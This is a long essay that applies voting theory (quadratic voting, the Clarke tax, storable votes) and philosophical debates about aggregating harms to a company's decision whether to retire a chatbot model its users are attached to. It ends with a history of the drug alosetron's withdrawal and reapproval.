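Some philosophers object to adding up preferences even when a perfect common scale is available. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from anything it receives than other people lose by giving it up. Always maximising the sum would mean sacrificing everyone else to the monster. By the same rule, a single user who would lose 1,000 units could keep the model against the wishes of all 990.

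Defenders of the sum can reply that no human being is like this, and that our intuitions about a creature so unlike us are unreliable. That answers the philosophical objection better than the practical one, because a company can't look inside its users and anyone can pretend to be a utility monster. (Adding up many small gains to outweigh one large loss raises a separate moral objection, which the next section covers.)

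### Why the price of votes should rise

Charging for votes is one way to discourage exaggeration. Suppose each vote costs 1 unit, and everyone thinks an extra vote would raise their side's chance of winning by one percentage point. An attached user expects to gain 1.5 units from a vote, so she buys many. Everyone else expects to gain 0.01 units and buys none. The ten attached users would win even if 100,000 people stood to gain from removal. Posner and Weyl use a similar example to show that selling votes at a flat price gives control to whoever cares most, however many people are on the other side.

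Under quadratic voting, v votes cost v². The first vote costs 1, the second costs another 3 and the third another 5. Suppose a voter would gain u if her side won instead of losing, and believes that each vote raises its chance of winning by p. Her expected net benefit from v votes is:

p × u × v − v²

Each extra vote brings her pu and costs her about 2v, so she stops buying when the two are equal:

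v = pu / 2

Her votes are therefore proportional to her stake. If everyone has the same p, the 990 users buy 495p votes to remove the model and the ten buy 750p votes to keep it. The model stays, as it does when the company adds up utilities, but the company never has to ask anyone how much they care.

Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that when all voters agree on p, a price proportional to the square of the votes bought is the only kind that always favours the side with more at stake. The table shows why, using the original example and another in which the ten would lose only 50 units each, so the total stakes favour removal by 990 to 500. In every row, prices are set so that someone with a stake of 1 buys one vote, which gives the side for removal 990 votes.

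| Price of v votes | A voter's votes are proportional to | Votes to keep if each of the ten loses 150 | Votes to keep if each of the ten loses 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | u² | 225,000 | 25,000 |
| v² | u | 1,500 | 500 |
| v³ | √u | 122 | 71 |

The ten win both times if the price rises too slowly and lose both times if it rises too quickly. Only the quadratic price gives the same answer as the sum in both cases. Lalley and Weyl describe the rule as a midpoint between dictatorship by the most intense voter and majority rule.

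### Do voters behave this way?

Voters do not all have the same p. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, work out how people would vote if each made the best choice given what the others were doing. When the stakes on the two sides balance on average, people buy votes almost in proportion to what they have at stake. When one side has more at stake, that side usually wins, but someone on the other side, whom Lalley and Weyl call an extremist, may care enough to buy the votes needed to win alone.

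Under quadratic voting, people keep buying votes because an extremist might overturn the result. If nobody could, people would buy very few votes, and the election would then be cheap to buy. The favoured side therefore buys just enough votes that only someone with one of the most extreme stakes would find it worthwhile to outbid them all. The chance that such a person exists is roughly inversely proportional to the population's size. Quadratic voting is therefore efficient in large populations, in the sense that the expected loss of total utility, as a share of what is possible, falls towards zero as the population grows.

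This proof assumes that voters are very good at mathematics and that their stakes are independent draws from a smooth distribution that everyone knows. The stakes in the example, which form two tight clusters at 1 and 150, don't fit that description.

Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, doubt that real voters would come close to buying votes in proportion to the strength of their preferences. If a voter has a one-in-a-million chance of changing an outcome worth $10,000 to her, the expected benefit is one cent, too little to justify the trouble of voting. People who vote anyway must have other motives, such as a sense of duty, and may well buy a single vote for a dollar because that seems normal.

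Suppose the stakes in the example are in dollars and each of the 990 does exactly this. To win, each of the ten would have to buy slightly more than 99 votes, spending about $9,800 to avoid a loss of $150. They would do better to give up, and the model would be retired, as under majority rule. Lalley and Weyl report that participants in laboratory experiments bought votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. However, a laboratory group is tiny compared with ChatGPT's user base, so each vote in the laboratory is much more likely to affect the outcome.

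### Splitting votes between accounts

Because each extra vote costs more than the last, quadratic voting also rewards people who can divide their votes among several accounts. Suppose an attached user buys 150 votes with credits. From one account, they cost her 150², or 22,500 credits. If she buys 75 votes from each of two accounts, she pays 2 × 75², or 11,250. With k accounts she pays 22,500/k, so 150 accounts would reduce the cost to 150 credits, and she could use the savings to buy more votes.

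She could also cheat without false accounts. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes a voter with four coins, enough to buy two votes. If she secretly pays one coin each to four people who don't care about the outcome, and they vote her way, she gets four votes for the same money. Such people would be easy to find when a model has lost most of its users, because nearly everyone else on the service is indifferent to it. Quadratic voting is therefore easiest to cheat in the situation Dahl describes, where a minority cares intensely and the majority is indifferent.

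Under quadratic voting, a colluding group pays least for a given number of votes by splitting them equally among its members. The group also has reason to buy more votes than its members would alone, because each vote benefits all of them. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) estimates that between three and seven of the most extreme voters could be enough to distort a referendum in California if nobody expected them to collude. If each member could quietly break the agreement when it suited them, the group might need nearly 100.

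Weyl argues that the authorities would probably detect a conspiracy of that size. But a campaign like Keep4o would not need to conspire, because it could simply tell its thousands of supporters how many votes to buy. Kaplow and Kominers point out that group loyalty can have the same effect as collusion and is more stable, because loyal members do not want to cheat one another.

### The Clarke tax

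In 1971, Edward Clarke proposed another way to get honest answers. Everyone states what the outcome is worth to them, and the side with the larger total wins. A voter pays a tax only if her statement changed the result, and the tax equals the net loss she caused everyone else.

If all 1,000 users in the example answer honestly, the model stays by 1,500 to 990 and nobody pays anything, because the total for keeping it would still be 1,350 without any one of the ten attached users. With only seven attached users, the model would stay by 1,050 to 990. Without any one of the seven, it would be removed by 990 to 900, so each would pay a tax of 90 units, less than the 150 that keeping the model is worth to her. Exaggerating wouldn't reduce her tax, and it could change the decision only when the tax would be more than the decision was worth to her.

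But two people can defeat the system by exaggerating their losses. In the earlier case, where each of the ten would lose only 50 units, the model should be retired. If two of them each claim they would lose 10,000, the total for keeping it becomes 20,400. Neither pays anything, because the other's claim would have been enough to keep the model. Casella and Sanchez add that taxes of this kind can bankrupt people, and that voters may not want to take part if the scheme has to balance its budget.

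### Equal budgets across several decisions

If votes cost money, rich people can buy more of them. Several schemes avoid this by giving everyone the same budget of votes or credits to spread across multiple decisions, so people who want more influence over one decision have to give up influence over others. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues analyse one such scheme in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024). People divide a fixed number of credits between several options, and the credits they use on each option equal the square of their votes for it.

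Such a budget can't measure intensity if the ballot has only one yes-or-no question. If a company gives each user 100 credits to vote on retiring one model, and the credits have no other use, everyone will spend them all and cast ten votes. With 990 users in favor and ten against, retirement wins by 9,900 votes to 100. If the ballot includes several decisions, the ten attached users can still cast at most 100 votes in total on the model. They would win by one vote if nine-tenths of the majority spent nothing on the question and the other 99 people cast one vote each. An equal budget protects everyone from a utility monster, but a very small minority can win only if almost everyone else ignores the question.

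Storable votes are simpler. In the version that Casella and Sanchez tested, each person has one ordinary vote on every proposal and a bonus vote to add to any one of them. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, found that people cast more votes on the decisions they cared about more. The welfare gains were very close to what theory predicted, even though participants did not follow the optimal strategy.

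In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians online and asked how they would vote on four propositions being prepared for the state ballot. The propositions dealt with bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure bonds. Each participant divided 100 points among the four to show how much each mattered to them. Half of the participants then used storable votes. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, each on a different proposition.

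On all four propositions, both systems gave the same result as majority rule. In the quadratic sample the immigration proposal failed by 136 to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. To find out how often the systems would differ, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates at random from each sample. The table gives averages over four assumptions about how people vote. Welfare is the number of points held by the winning sides, on a scale where deciding by coin toss scores 0% and always choosing the side with more points scores 100%.

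| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least one proposition | 35% | 30% |
| Welfare under majority rule in the same sample | 71% | 94% |
| Welfare under the new system | 85% | 98% |
| Simulations with a minority victory that lowered welfare | 11% | 31% |

Storable votes and quadratic voting both did better on average than majority rule, but the differences in welfare were small enough to be due to chance. The two samples also happened to differ in how much room they left for improvement. When Casella and Sanchez pooled them, a minority victory lowered welfare in 14% of cases under storable votes and 13% under quadratic voting. People also concentrated their votes more than they should have. In the quadratic sample, 40% chose the single heavy vote, while theory recommended it for 24%.

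These results are encouraging for large minorities, such as the near-half of participants who lost the immigration vote, but they offer little to a minority of 1%. Even with a bonus vote each, the ten attached users would have 20 votes against at least 990. The points also measure only how much each proposition mattered compared with the other three, so someone who cared intensely about all four had the same 100 points as someone who hardly cared about any.

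### When a company runs the vote

All of these rules count only the people who take part, and some of the people with the most to lose from keeping a model can't take part. People who have died can't vote, people whom the model will harm next year don't know it yet, and victims who never used the service have no account. In the example, the ten win by 510 units. If keeping the model also creates a one-in-a-hundred chance that an outsider loses 60,000 units, the expected loss is 600 units and removal becomes the better choice, but a vote among the users would not reveal this.

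Users who buy votes on whether to keep a model would be voting on risks to other people. A user can decide that GPT-4o is worth some risk to herself, at least if she is thinking clearly, but she has no authority to accept a risk on a stranger's behalf. Paying for votes also gives her no reason to consider the stranger's risk, since the price makes her weigh only what she cares about. A man whose delusions the model encourages might buy 150 votes to keep it. Those votes would accurately reflect how much he wants the model, but not whether it is good for him.

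If votes cost money, wealth also distorts the result. The squared price makes large purchases expensive, but someone willing to pay ten times as much for the same outcome still buys ten times as many votes. Posner and Weyl would return the money to all voters in equal shares. A company that kept the money would have a reason to threaten popular models with retirement.

Equal credits remove the advantage of wealth but make extra accounts more valuable, because each new account gets its own credits. A company could limit this by giving credits only to accounts that existed before it announced the vote, or to people whose identity it had checked. Neither measure would stop users from asking indifferent friends to vote on their behalf.

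Lalley and Weyl themselves advise against using quadratic voting for high-stakes decisions in politics or corporate governance until there have been more small-scale experiments. A company could reasonably start with a choice that affects almost only the voters, such as which of several harmless old models to keep when it has room for only two. If there is evidence that a model harms people, the company could still use a vote, as an alternative to surveys and prices, to estimate how much the model's users would lose if it were retired. It would have to estimate the harm separately, including harm to people who have no vote, and weigh it against the users' loss.

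## Large losses to a few against small losses to many

In an invented example, a company knows that if it retires an old model, 10,000 attached users will grieve for six months. If it keeps the model for another year, four more people will die. Keeping it will also make the menu longer, which will take a minute over the year from each of the service's 500 million other users. Even with perfect data, the company would have to decide whether the grief of 10,000 people can outweigh four deaths, and whether 500 million lost minutes should affect the decision at all.

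### Urgency and intensity

Wanting something badly doesn't by itself oblige other people to provide it. In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) gives the example of a man who would go without decent food to build a monument to his god. He may want the monument more than he wants to eat, but we have much less reason to help him build it than to help him get enough food. Porter (2024) explains in *Enacted Appreciation and the Meta-Normative Structure of Urgency* that, on this account, an interest is urgent to the extent that its effect on our wellbeing changes what support others owe us.

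A survey or a vote can therefore accurately measure how intensely people feel and still not show how strong their claims are. To judge urgency, the company needs a standard that doesn't depend on what each person wants, such as how far a loss affects someone's health, work or close relationships. Scanlon himself found the reasons for preferring such a standard inconclusive and possibly circular. The company's staff might also wrongly call a loss trivial because they have never been lonely.

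How urgent it is to keep GPT-4o depends on what a user would lose if it were retired. If she simply prefers its style, her loss is like the loss of the monument. The company may owe her notice and a chance to save her work, but other people needn't accept a serious risk so that she can keep a style she likes.

A user's claim is stronger if losing GPT-4o would mean losing a relationship, because nearly everyone needs close ties. Taking away a lonely person's companion needs more justification than never having provided one, even though we don't usually think anyone must provide one. Whether GPT-4o could return her affection matters less than it might seem, since her grief is just as painful either way.

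If a model helps a user cope with an illness, the user's claim to keep it may be as urgent as a claim to treatment. Brandon Estrella, for example, credits GPT-4o with helping him manage chronic pain. His urgent claim is to pain relief, so the strength of his claim to GPT-4o depends on how much worse he would do with the best alternative. If another model or a pain clinic helped him as much, he would have an urgent claim to that help and only a preference for GPT-4o. If nothing else worked, he would have an urgent claim to GPT-4o itself.

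### Adding everything up

Under full aggregation, the company would choose the option with the best total, however unevenly the losses fall. Harsanyi's theorem gives this view some formal support. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends the view's least attractive implication, that some finite number of mild headaches would be worse than one person's death.

His argument uses a chain of steps. A large enough number of severe mutilations is worse than one death. A larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and sprains to headaches. If each outcome is worse than the one before, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, the headaches are worse than the death.

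Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the argument's premises. They could hold that no number of mutilations is worse than one death, but then it would be better for everyone in the universe to suffer severe mutilation than for one person to die. Or they could deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. A driver who must cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches might then find each option worse than one of the others, and would have no acceptable choice.

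Norcross also argues that most of us already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives, and the main drawback would be slower journeys. Few people think the government is obliged to impose it.

To apply this view to the example, we need a common unit. Suppose each death takes away 40 years of life, grief makes life 10% worse while it lasts, and a minute spent on a menu is a minute lost. The deaths then come to 160 years, the grief to 500 and the menu to about 950. The grief outweighs the deaths, so the company should keep the model if nobody else were affected. But the deaths and the menu time together outweigh the grief, so the company should retire it. If the longer menu added 20 seconds per person instead of a minute, the grief would outweigh both, and the company should keep the model.

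It is hard to believe that the fate of four people and 10,000 others should depend on whether a menu wastes 20 seconds or 60. Norcross could fairly reply that our intuitions are unreliable for numbers as large as 500 million. Still, someone who finds the result absurd has a reason to look for a view that doesn't add up every loss.

### Taurek's doubt about numbers

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) rejects adding up different people's losses. He imagines having a supply of a life-saving drug. One man, David, needs all of it to survive, while five strangers need only a fifth of it each. Most people think we should save the five, other things being equal.

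Taurek imagines that the drug belongs to David. David would do nothing wrong by taking it himself, and if told that five deaths are worse than one, he would ask "Worse for whom?", since none of the five would lose more than one life. Taurek argues that if David may put his own life first, someone else who owns the drug and cares about David may also put David's life first. The greater number therefore can't create a duty to save the five. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an equal chance, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side.

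He thinks people who count lives treat human beings like valuable objects in a fire, where five are worth more to the owner than one. Likewise, many minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, argues against inferring what the rest of us may do from what David may do. Suppose we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. The second stranger may be entitled to save his own arm rather than the first stranger's life, because the arm is his. We would lose nothing by saving the life, so we don't share his excuse.

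This objection is convincing, and it matters for a company. If retiring a model would lead to five suicides and keeping it would lead to one death, Taurek's view would allow the company to toss a coin, even though its own life is not at stake. Taurek makes an exception for special obligations, such as contracts, and a company has obligations to its customers. But both the attached users and most of those at risk are customers, so this exception may not help the company much in choosing between them.

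### Comparing people one at a time

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon presents a form of contractualism in which an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide whether someone can reasonably reject a principle, we compare that person's objection with everyone else's, one at a time.

Scanlon's best-known example concerns Jones, a television station worker who is getting extremely painful shocks from equipment that has fallen on his arm in the transmitter room. His rescuers can either interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes or leave him in pain for an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, no matter how many people are watching, because no single viewer's objection to the interruption is nearly as strong as Jones's objection to waiting. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram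 (2006) doubts, somewhat jokingly, that ordinary people share this conviction.

On this view, the company in the example should retire the model, because a person who would die has a stronger objection than anyone who would grieve for six months. The longer menu is irrelevant because nobody has much of an objection to losing a minute. But if retirement would lead one attached user to kill herself, her objection would be as strong as that of anyone the model would kill. Scanlon allows the number of people affected to break ties of this kind, so the four deaths would outweigh the one.

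Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, argues that the number of people affected should count for more than this. Suppose doctors can give either one patient 20 more years of life or a thousand other patients five more years each. If we compare the patients one at a time, the first has the strongest claim. Parfit thinks the thousand could reasonably object that together they would lose 5,000 years.

*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) sets out another of Parfit's arguments against ignoring tiny benefits. Suppose that in a community of just over a million people, we repeatedly choose between giving one person another year of life and giving a minute to each of a million others. If we choose the year every time, until everyone has had a turn, each person gains a year but misses a million minutes, which is almost two years, so everyone ends up worse off than if we had chosen the minutes.

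This shows that we shouldn't ignore losses merely because each decision causes only a small one. But we can apply the one-at-a-time comparison to a whole policy by asking what each person would lose over all the decisions. If a company kept a thousand old models and each took a minute of every user's time, each user would lose about 17 hours. That is still a weak objection compared with a death, or even with months of grief. Parfit's first argument challenges Scanlon's position more strongly, because five years of life is a serious loss.

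### Limited aggregation

Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep the best parts of both approaches. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposed adding up smaller claims against a larger one only if each is strong enough relative to it. On this view, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, 63.9% gave this pair of answers. Another 31.2% thought no number of either could outweigh a death, and 4.1% thought enough of either could.

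Any such view needs a way to tell which claims are strong enough. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, imagines someone who favours himself over a stranger as much as morality permits. If he could put his own claim ahead of the stranger's, we should count it against the stranger's. A man may use his own resources to save himself from paraplegia even if a stranger dies as a result, so a claim to be saved from paraplegia counts against a claim to be saved from death. He may not do so to avoid a headache, so a claim to be spared a headache does not count against a claim to be saved from death.

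The test for an attached user is whether it would be acceptable for her to keep the model if a stranger would die because of it. Most of us would probably say no if losing it would cause her six months of ordinary grief, but yes if it would bring back disabling pain or severe depression. People who would save their dog before a stranger might disagree about the grief. If 500 of the 10,000 attached users face the more serious losses, the company should weigh those 500 claims together against the four deaths and leave out the other 9,500. If the harm on the other side were less serious, such as a psychotic episode from which the person recovers, the company should probably count the ordinary grief too.

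Taurek asks almost the same question about what a person may do for herself. But when the answer is yes, he concludes that nobody else has a duty to choose either way, while Voorhoeve adds up the claims.

The lost minutes do not count against either death or grief. Daniel Hausman objected that public health systems treat minor ailments when they could spend the money on saving lives. Voorhoeve replied that a few of these ailments become serious, so treating them can also satisfy strong claims. Retiring a chatbot could do the same. If engineers who no longer had to maintain the old model fixed a fault that gave some users dangerous medical advice, those users would have strong claims to the old model's retirement. A company that wants to justify a retirement by its benefits to the majority should therefore look for serious benefits to particular people, because the convenience of a shorter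 menu decides the matter only under full aggregation. On the other views, the dispute is between attached users and the people the model would harm.

#### Inconsistent choices

One objection to limited aggregation is that it can make the right choice depend on an option nobody takes. Suppose we can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, and limited aggregation favors saving the billion. We then discover that we could save one person from death instead. A lost finger is too minor to count against death, so we set aside the billion people's claims. The thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh the one death, so we now save the thousand instead of the billion, and the one person still dies.

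Voorhoeve compares this to having a spare room. You may decline to take in an asylum seeker because you want to live alone. But if an acquaintance then asks for the room, and you once promised it to him, you can no longer keep it empty just for your own comfort. You could still give it to the asylum seeker, whose need is greater. The promise rules out keeping the room empty even if the acquaintance doesn't get it, and the threat of death may rule out an option in the same way.

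Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* develops a harder problem, first raised by Patrick Tomlin, about adding people to the groups we could save. If a death counts as 1,000 units, paraplegia as 100 and a lost finger as 1, then eleven people facing paraplegia (1,100) take priority over one facing death (1,000). Suppose 300 people who would each lose a finger join the first group, and 200 join the second. The 300 don't count because they compete with a death, but the 200 do because they compete only with paraplegia. The second group now takes priority, by 1,200 to 1,100, even though the first group gained more people.

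We can prevent this by comparing every claim with the strongest one in the whole decision, so that no fingers count if anyone's life is at stake. But then two groups that win separate decisions can lose when those decisions are combined. Eleven cases of paraplegia still outweigh one death, and in a separate decision with no deaths, 300 lost fingers outweigh two cases of paraplegia. If we combine the decisions, the fingers stop counting, and the two groups that lost separately win by 1,200 to 1,100.

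*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* concedes that the first result would be devastating but points out that we can avoid it. It accepts the second as unavoidable but tolerable. A company might still find the second awkward. For example, OpenAI retired GPT-4o together with several other models. On this version of limited aggregation, deciding about them all at once could give a different answer from deciding about each in turn.

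Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that cases with risk and several decisions defeat every view of this kind. Patrick Wu (2021) replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the same argument works without risk. He thinks these views really conflict with principles about how choices at different times should fit together, which we have independent reasons to reject. Limited aggregation remains defensible, but it is less tidy than adding everything up.

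### Risk beforehand and harm afterwards

A real company would not know who was going to die. Suppose 400,000 people use the old model and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of dying because of it this year. On average, four of them would die, and there is a 98% chance that at least one would.

Contractualists disagree about how to judge such a risk. Those who take an ex ante view look at each person's prospects beforehand and discount a possible harm by its probability, while those who take an ex post view give full weight to the objections of whoever turns out to suffer.

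Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with a choice of vaccines for a million children who face a deadly virus. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a lasting injury much less bad than death. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If that is a good gamble for each child, no parent could object to it beforehand, although about a thousand children will die. A third vaccine is certain to protect 999,000 children completely and to fail for a thousand whom doctors can already name. Those thousand have a powerful objection, so we should choose the first vaccine over the third. On the ex post view, the second vaccine is as objectionable as the third, because about as many children die.

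A one-in-100,000 risk of death is very roughly the risk of driving 800 miles in the United States. Many attached users would accept that risk to keep a companion for a year, so keeping the model could be permissible on the ex ante view. But at least one person will almost certainly die, and on the ex post view that person's objection is stronger than that of any user who would grieve for the model.

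The two views also lead to different responses to an argument in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998). Norcross says it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. It is also better for the five million to run that risk than for each to have a headache all day. So one death is better than five million headaches. On the ex ante view, we can reject the first step, because someone facing certain death has a much stronger objection than someone facing a tiny risk. On the ex post view, we would probably have to reject the second step and choose the headaches over the risk.

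That makes the ex post view very strict. Road and air travel kill people every year for benefits that are small for each traveller. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen therefore proposes comparing both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

The ex ante view has a different weakness, which is that its answer can change with what we know. Suppose all the risk in the example falls on 4,000 users who are prone to psychosis. Each of them has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, a hundred times the average, and may have a strong objection to the model. The expected number of deaths is still four. If the company never finds out who the 4,000 are, it can say that everyone faces a tiny risk. An ex ante standard would therefore reward the company for not finding out, unless it required the company to use information it has or could easily get. OpenAI's systems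 for detecting distress could help identify some of the users at higher risk.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also makes it hard to explain why a company should compensate the victims. If the gamble was good for everyone beforehand, the losers seem to have no complaint. Yet a company that knowingly exposed its users to a deadly risk seems to owe something to the families of those who died.

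### Identified and statistical victims

People who are attached to a model can give their names and explain what they would lose. Most of the people it would harm next year are what economists call statistical victims, because we can estimate how many there will be but can't identify them.

Norcross thinks this difference affects our feelings but not what we should do. Television viewers send a lot of money for one named child who needs an operation, and sometimes less for thousands of children after a disaster. He imagines a governor who learns that a few people in New York have survived a catastrophe. If the governor destroyed the city with a hydrogen bomb, nobody could ever find out who the survivors had been, but Norcross thinks this would be no better than shooting them one by one.

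Frick, by contrast, thinks it can matter whether we know who the victims will be, because a person we know to be doomed has worse prospects than someone with a small chance of harm. That gives us a reason to treat certain death as worse than a small risk, but no reason to favour people just because we have seen their faces.

The lawsuits name some people whom GPT-4o allegedly harmed, but retiring the model in 2026 could not help those who had already died, such as a teenager in 2025. His death is evidence about the risk to others, and it may entitle his family to compensation. Retirement could protect only later victims and anyone who was still using the model and getting worse. Some of the people whom removal would harm most may be as hard to identify as those later victims, because people who confided only in the chatbot may never have told anyone how much they relied on it.

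### Consent to risk

An adult may accept a danger that a company couldn't justify imposing on her. We let people climb mountains, and a climber who understood the risk has a weaker complaint if she is hurt. If a user knows that GPT-4o has encouraged delusions in some people and still wants to use it, her informed choice is a good reason to let her.

Norcross shows that the same argument settles little about road deaths. Some victims are children, who had no say in how they travelled. Others die from air pollution without going near a car. Many adults can reach shops and doctors only by road, so they don't choose the risk very freely. A user who has nobody else to talk to doesn't choose very freely either, although taking the model away would not give her a better choice.

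Consent is a weaker justification for the risks of using a chatbot than for those of climbing a mountain, because a chatbot can affect the judgement of the person who accepted the risk. A climber can turn back when the weather changes, but a man whose delusions GPT-4o supports may see no reason to stop. His agreement from six months earlier doesn't show that he would accept what is happening to him now. While he was well, he could have agreed that the company should end his access if he showed certain signs. That would give more weight to his earlier, clearer judgement, but it would work only if the company could recognise the signs.

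Users also can't consent for other people, such as the mother in one of the lawsuits whose son killed her. The grief of a user's relatives is different, since we usually let people climb mountains even if their families object.

Suppose that of the four people who would die in the original example, one is 16, one was already deluded when he agreed to the risk, one is a user's mother, and one is a well-informed adult. Consent would weaken only the last person's objection. The company would still have to weigh the other three deaths against the grief of its attached users.

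## Drug withdrawals opposed by devoted patients

Some patients have fought to keep drugs they knew could kill them. Drug regulators have better evidence about benefits and harms than AI companies do, and some of their decisions are old enough to see what followed. The closest parallel to GPT-4o is alosetron, sold as Lotronex, which left the US market in November 2000 after several deaths. It returned in 2002, largely because patients asked for it.

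### Alosetron's approval and withdrawal

Irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) causes abdominal pain with diarrhoea, constipation or both. It doesn't shorten life, but people with severe IBS may be afraid to go anywhere without a toilet nearby. On 9 February 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved alosetron (Lotronex) for women with IBS. An FDA doctor, John Senior, had warned that the drug could cause ischaemic colitis, which is bowel damage from reduced blood flow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Lotronex Pulled Over Safety Fears*, senior officials approved it anyway, after a review of seven months instead of the usual year.

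By 17 November pharmacists had filled 474,115 prescriptions for the drug. By then the FDA (2000) had reviewed 70 serious cases, 49 of ischaemic colitis and 21 of severe constipation, which can block or rupture the bowel. Ten of these patients needed surgery and three died. Two other users died, but the FDA did not class their deaths under either complication.

On 28 November the FDA offered alosetron's manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome (soon to become GlaxoSmithKline), a choice between withdrawing the drug and restricting its distribution so that severely ill patients could keep taking it under close monitoring. Glaxo's chief medical officer told the Los Angeles Times that the proposed controls were "no-gos", and the company withdrew the drug the same day.

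### The patients' campaign

So many patients wrote to the FDA that Janet Woodcock, the head of its drug centre, published a reply within three weeks. *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (Woodcock, 2000) explained that the FDA had offered restricted distribution and was still willing to work on it. At a public hearing in April 2002, Diana Hoyt of Atlanta said she had taken four anti-diarrhoeal pills and put on a diaper so she could speak for a few minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Panel, Amid Patients' Pleas, Urges Clearing Lotronex for Sale* reports that two lawyers for injured patients argued against the drug's return.

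It is unclear how independent the campaign was. *The "Emergent Patient-Industry Complex" and Regulatory Capture* (2011) summarises Courtney Davis and John Abraham's study of FDA documents and interviews. One of the two patient groups behind the flood of emails got most of its money from Glaxo and said so. The other appeared to be a grassroots organisation. An FDA insider suspected that the company was behind it too, but nobody proved this. Company money doesn't make a patient's suffering less real, but it can affect whose suffering a committee hears about. Nobody who had nearly died of ischaemic colitis testified at the hearing.

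Davis and Abraham also argue that personal stories displaced scientific evidence. In trials, 51% of patients improved on alosetron and 36% on a placebo (Lacy, Chey and Chang, 2013, *An Evidence-Based Look at Misconceptions in the Treatment of Patients with IBS-D*). So roughly seven in ten of the patients who improved on the drug would have improved on a placebo, and no patient could tell whether she was in that group.

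However, some of the women who wrote to the FDA had stronger evidence than this suggests. Symptoms can return within a week or two of stopping alosetron, and the withdrawal forced everyone to stop. If a woman had tried other treatments for years without success, improved on alosetron and got worse again without it, the drug probably helped her. She knew when she was taking it, so this was not a blind test, but her experience deserved some weight.

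### The return in June 2002

On 7 June 2002 the FDA allowed alosetron back for women with severe IBS, mainly involving diarrhoea, who had not responded to conventional treatment. Fewer than 5% of IBS cases are severe, and only some of those mainly involve diarrhoea. Drug Topics, a trade magazine for pharmacists, called the reapproval of a withdrawn drug unprecedented. The FDA (2002) published these totals for the reports it had received by 8 March:

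| | Ischaemic colitis | Serious complications of constipation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 84 | 113 |
| Patients who went to hospital | 54 | 83 |
| Patients who had surgery | 11 | 34 |
| Deaths | 2 | 2 |

Other counts of deaths were higher. Wolfe and Stolley told the April hearing in *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)* that 13 users had died and that the FDA saw a strong association with the drug in seven of these deaths.

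The reports also missed many cases. In one large trial, 10 of 1,819 women taking alosetron developed ischaemic colitis within 24 weeks, compared with none of 899 on traditional treatment. If alosetron made no difference, the chance of all ten cases falling in the alosetron group would be about 2%. An FDA epidemiologist used the trials to estimate a rate of 16.9 cases per 1,000 patient-years (one patient-year is one person taking the drug for a year). The FDA gave patients a lower figure, about one case for every 350 women who took the drug for six months.

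If each prescription lasted a month, the prescriptions filled in 2000 covered about 39,500 patient-years. We would expect about 230 cases of ischaemic colitis at the lower rate and 670 at the higher one. The FDA knew of 84, so most cases probably went unreported.

The FDA admitted in *Lotronex Tablets (alosetron hydrochloride)*, a set of questions and answers for the public, that there were no known risk factors for colitis and that some patients might die. Because the agency could not predict which women would develop colitis, it limited the drug to those with the most to gain. The drug was no safer for these women, but they could expect more benefit in return for the risk.

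One analysis that Lacy and colleagues cite found that, for about every eight patients treated with alosetron, one more improved than would have on a placebo. If 350 women took the drug for six months, about 44 would improve because of it and one would develop ischaemic colitis. That risk may be worth taking for women who can't leave the house, but not for those with occasional cramps. Prometheus Laboratories, which by then sold alosetron, paid for the publication.

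Under the new programme, doctors had to declare that they were qualified to treat IBS and its complications, sign an agreement with each patient, and put a special sticker on every prescription. Patients agreed to stop taking the drug if they became constipated or if it hadn't helped after four weeks. The FDA's advisers had asked for more, including special training for doctors and a national database to follow every patient.

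### Public Citizen and The Lancet

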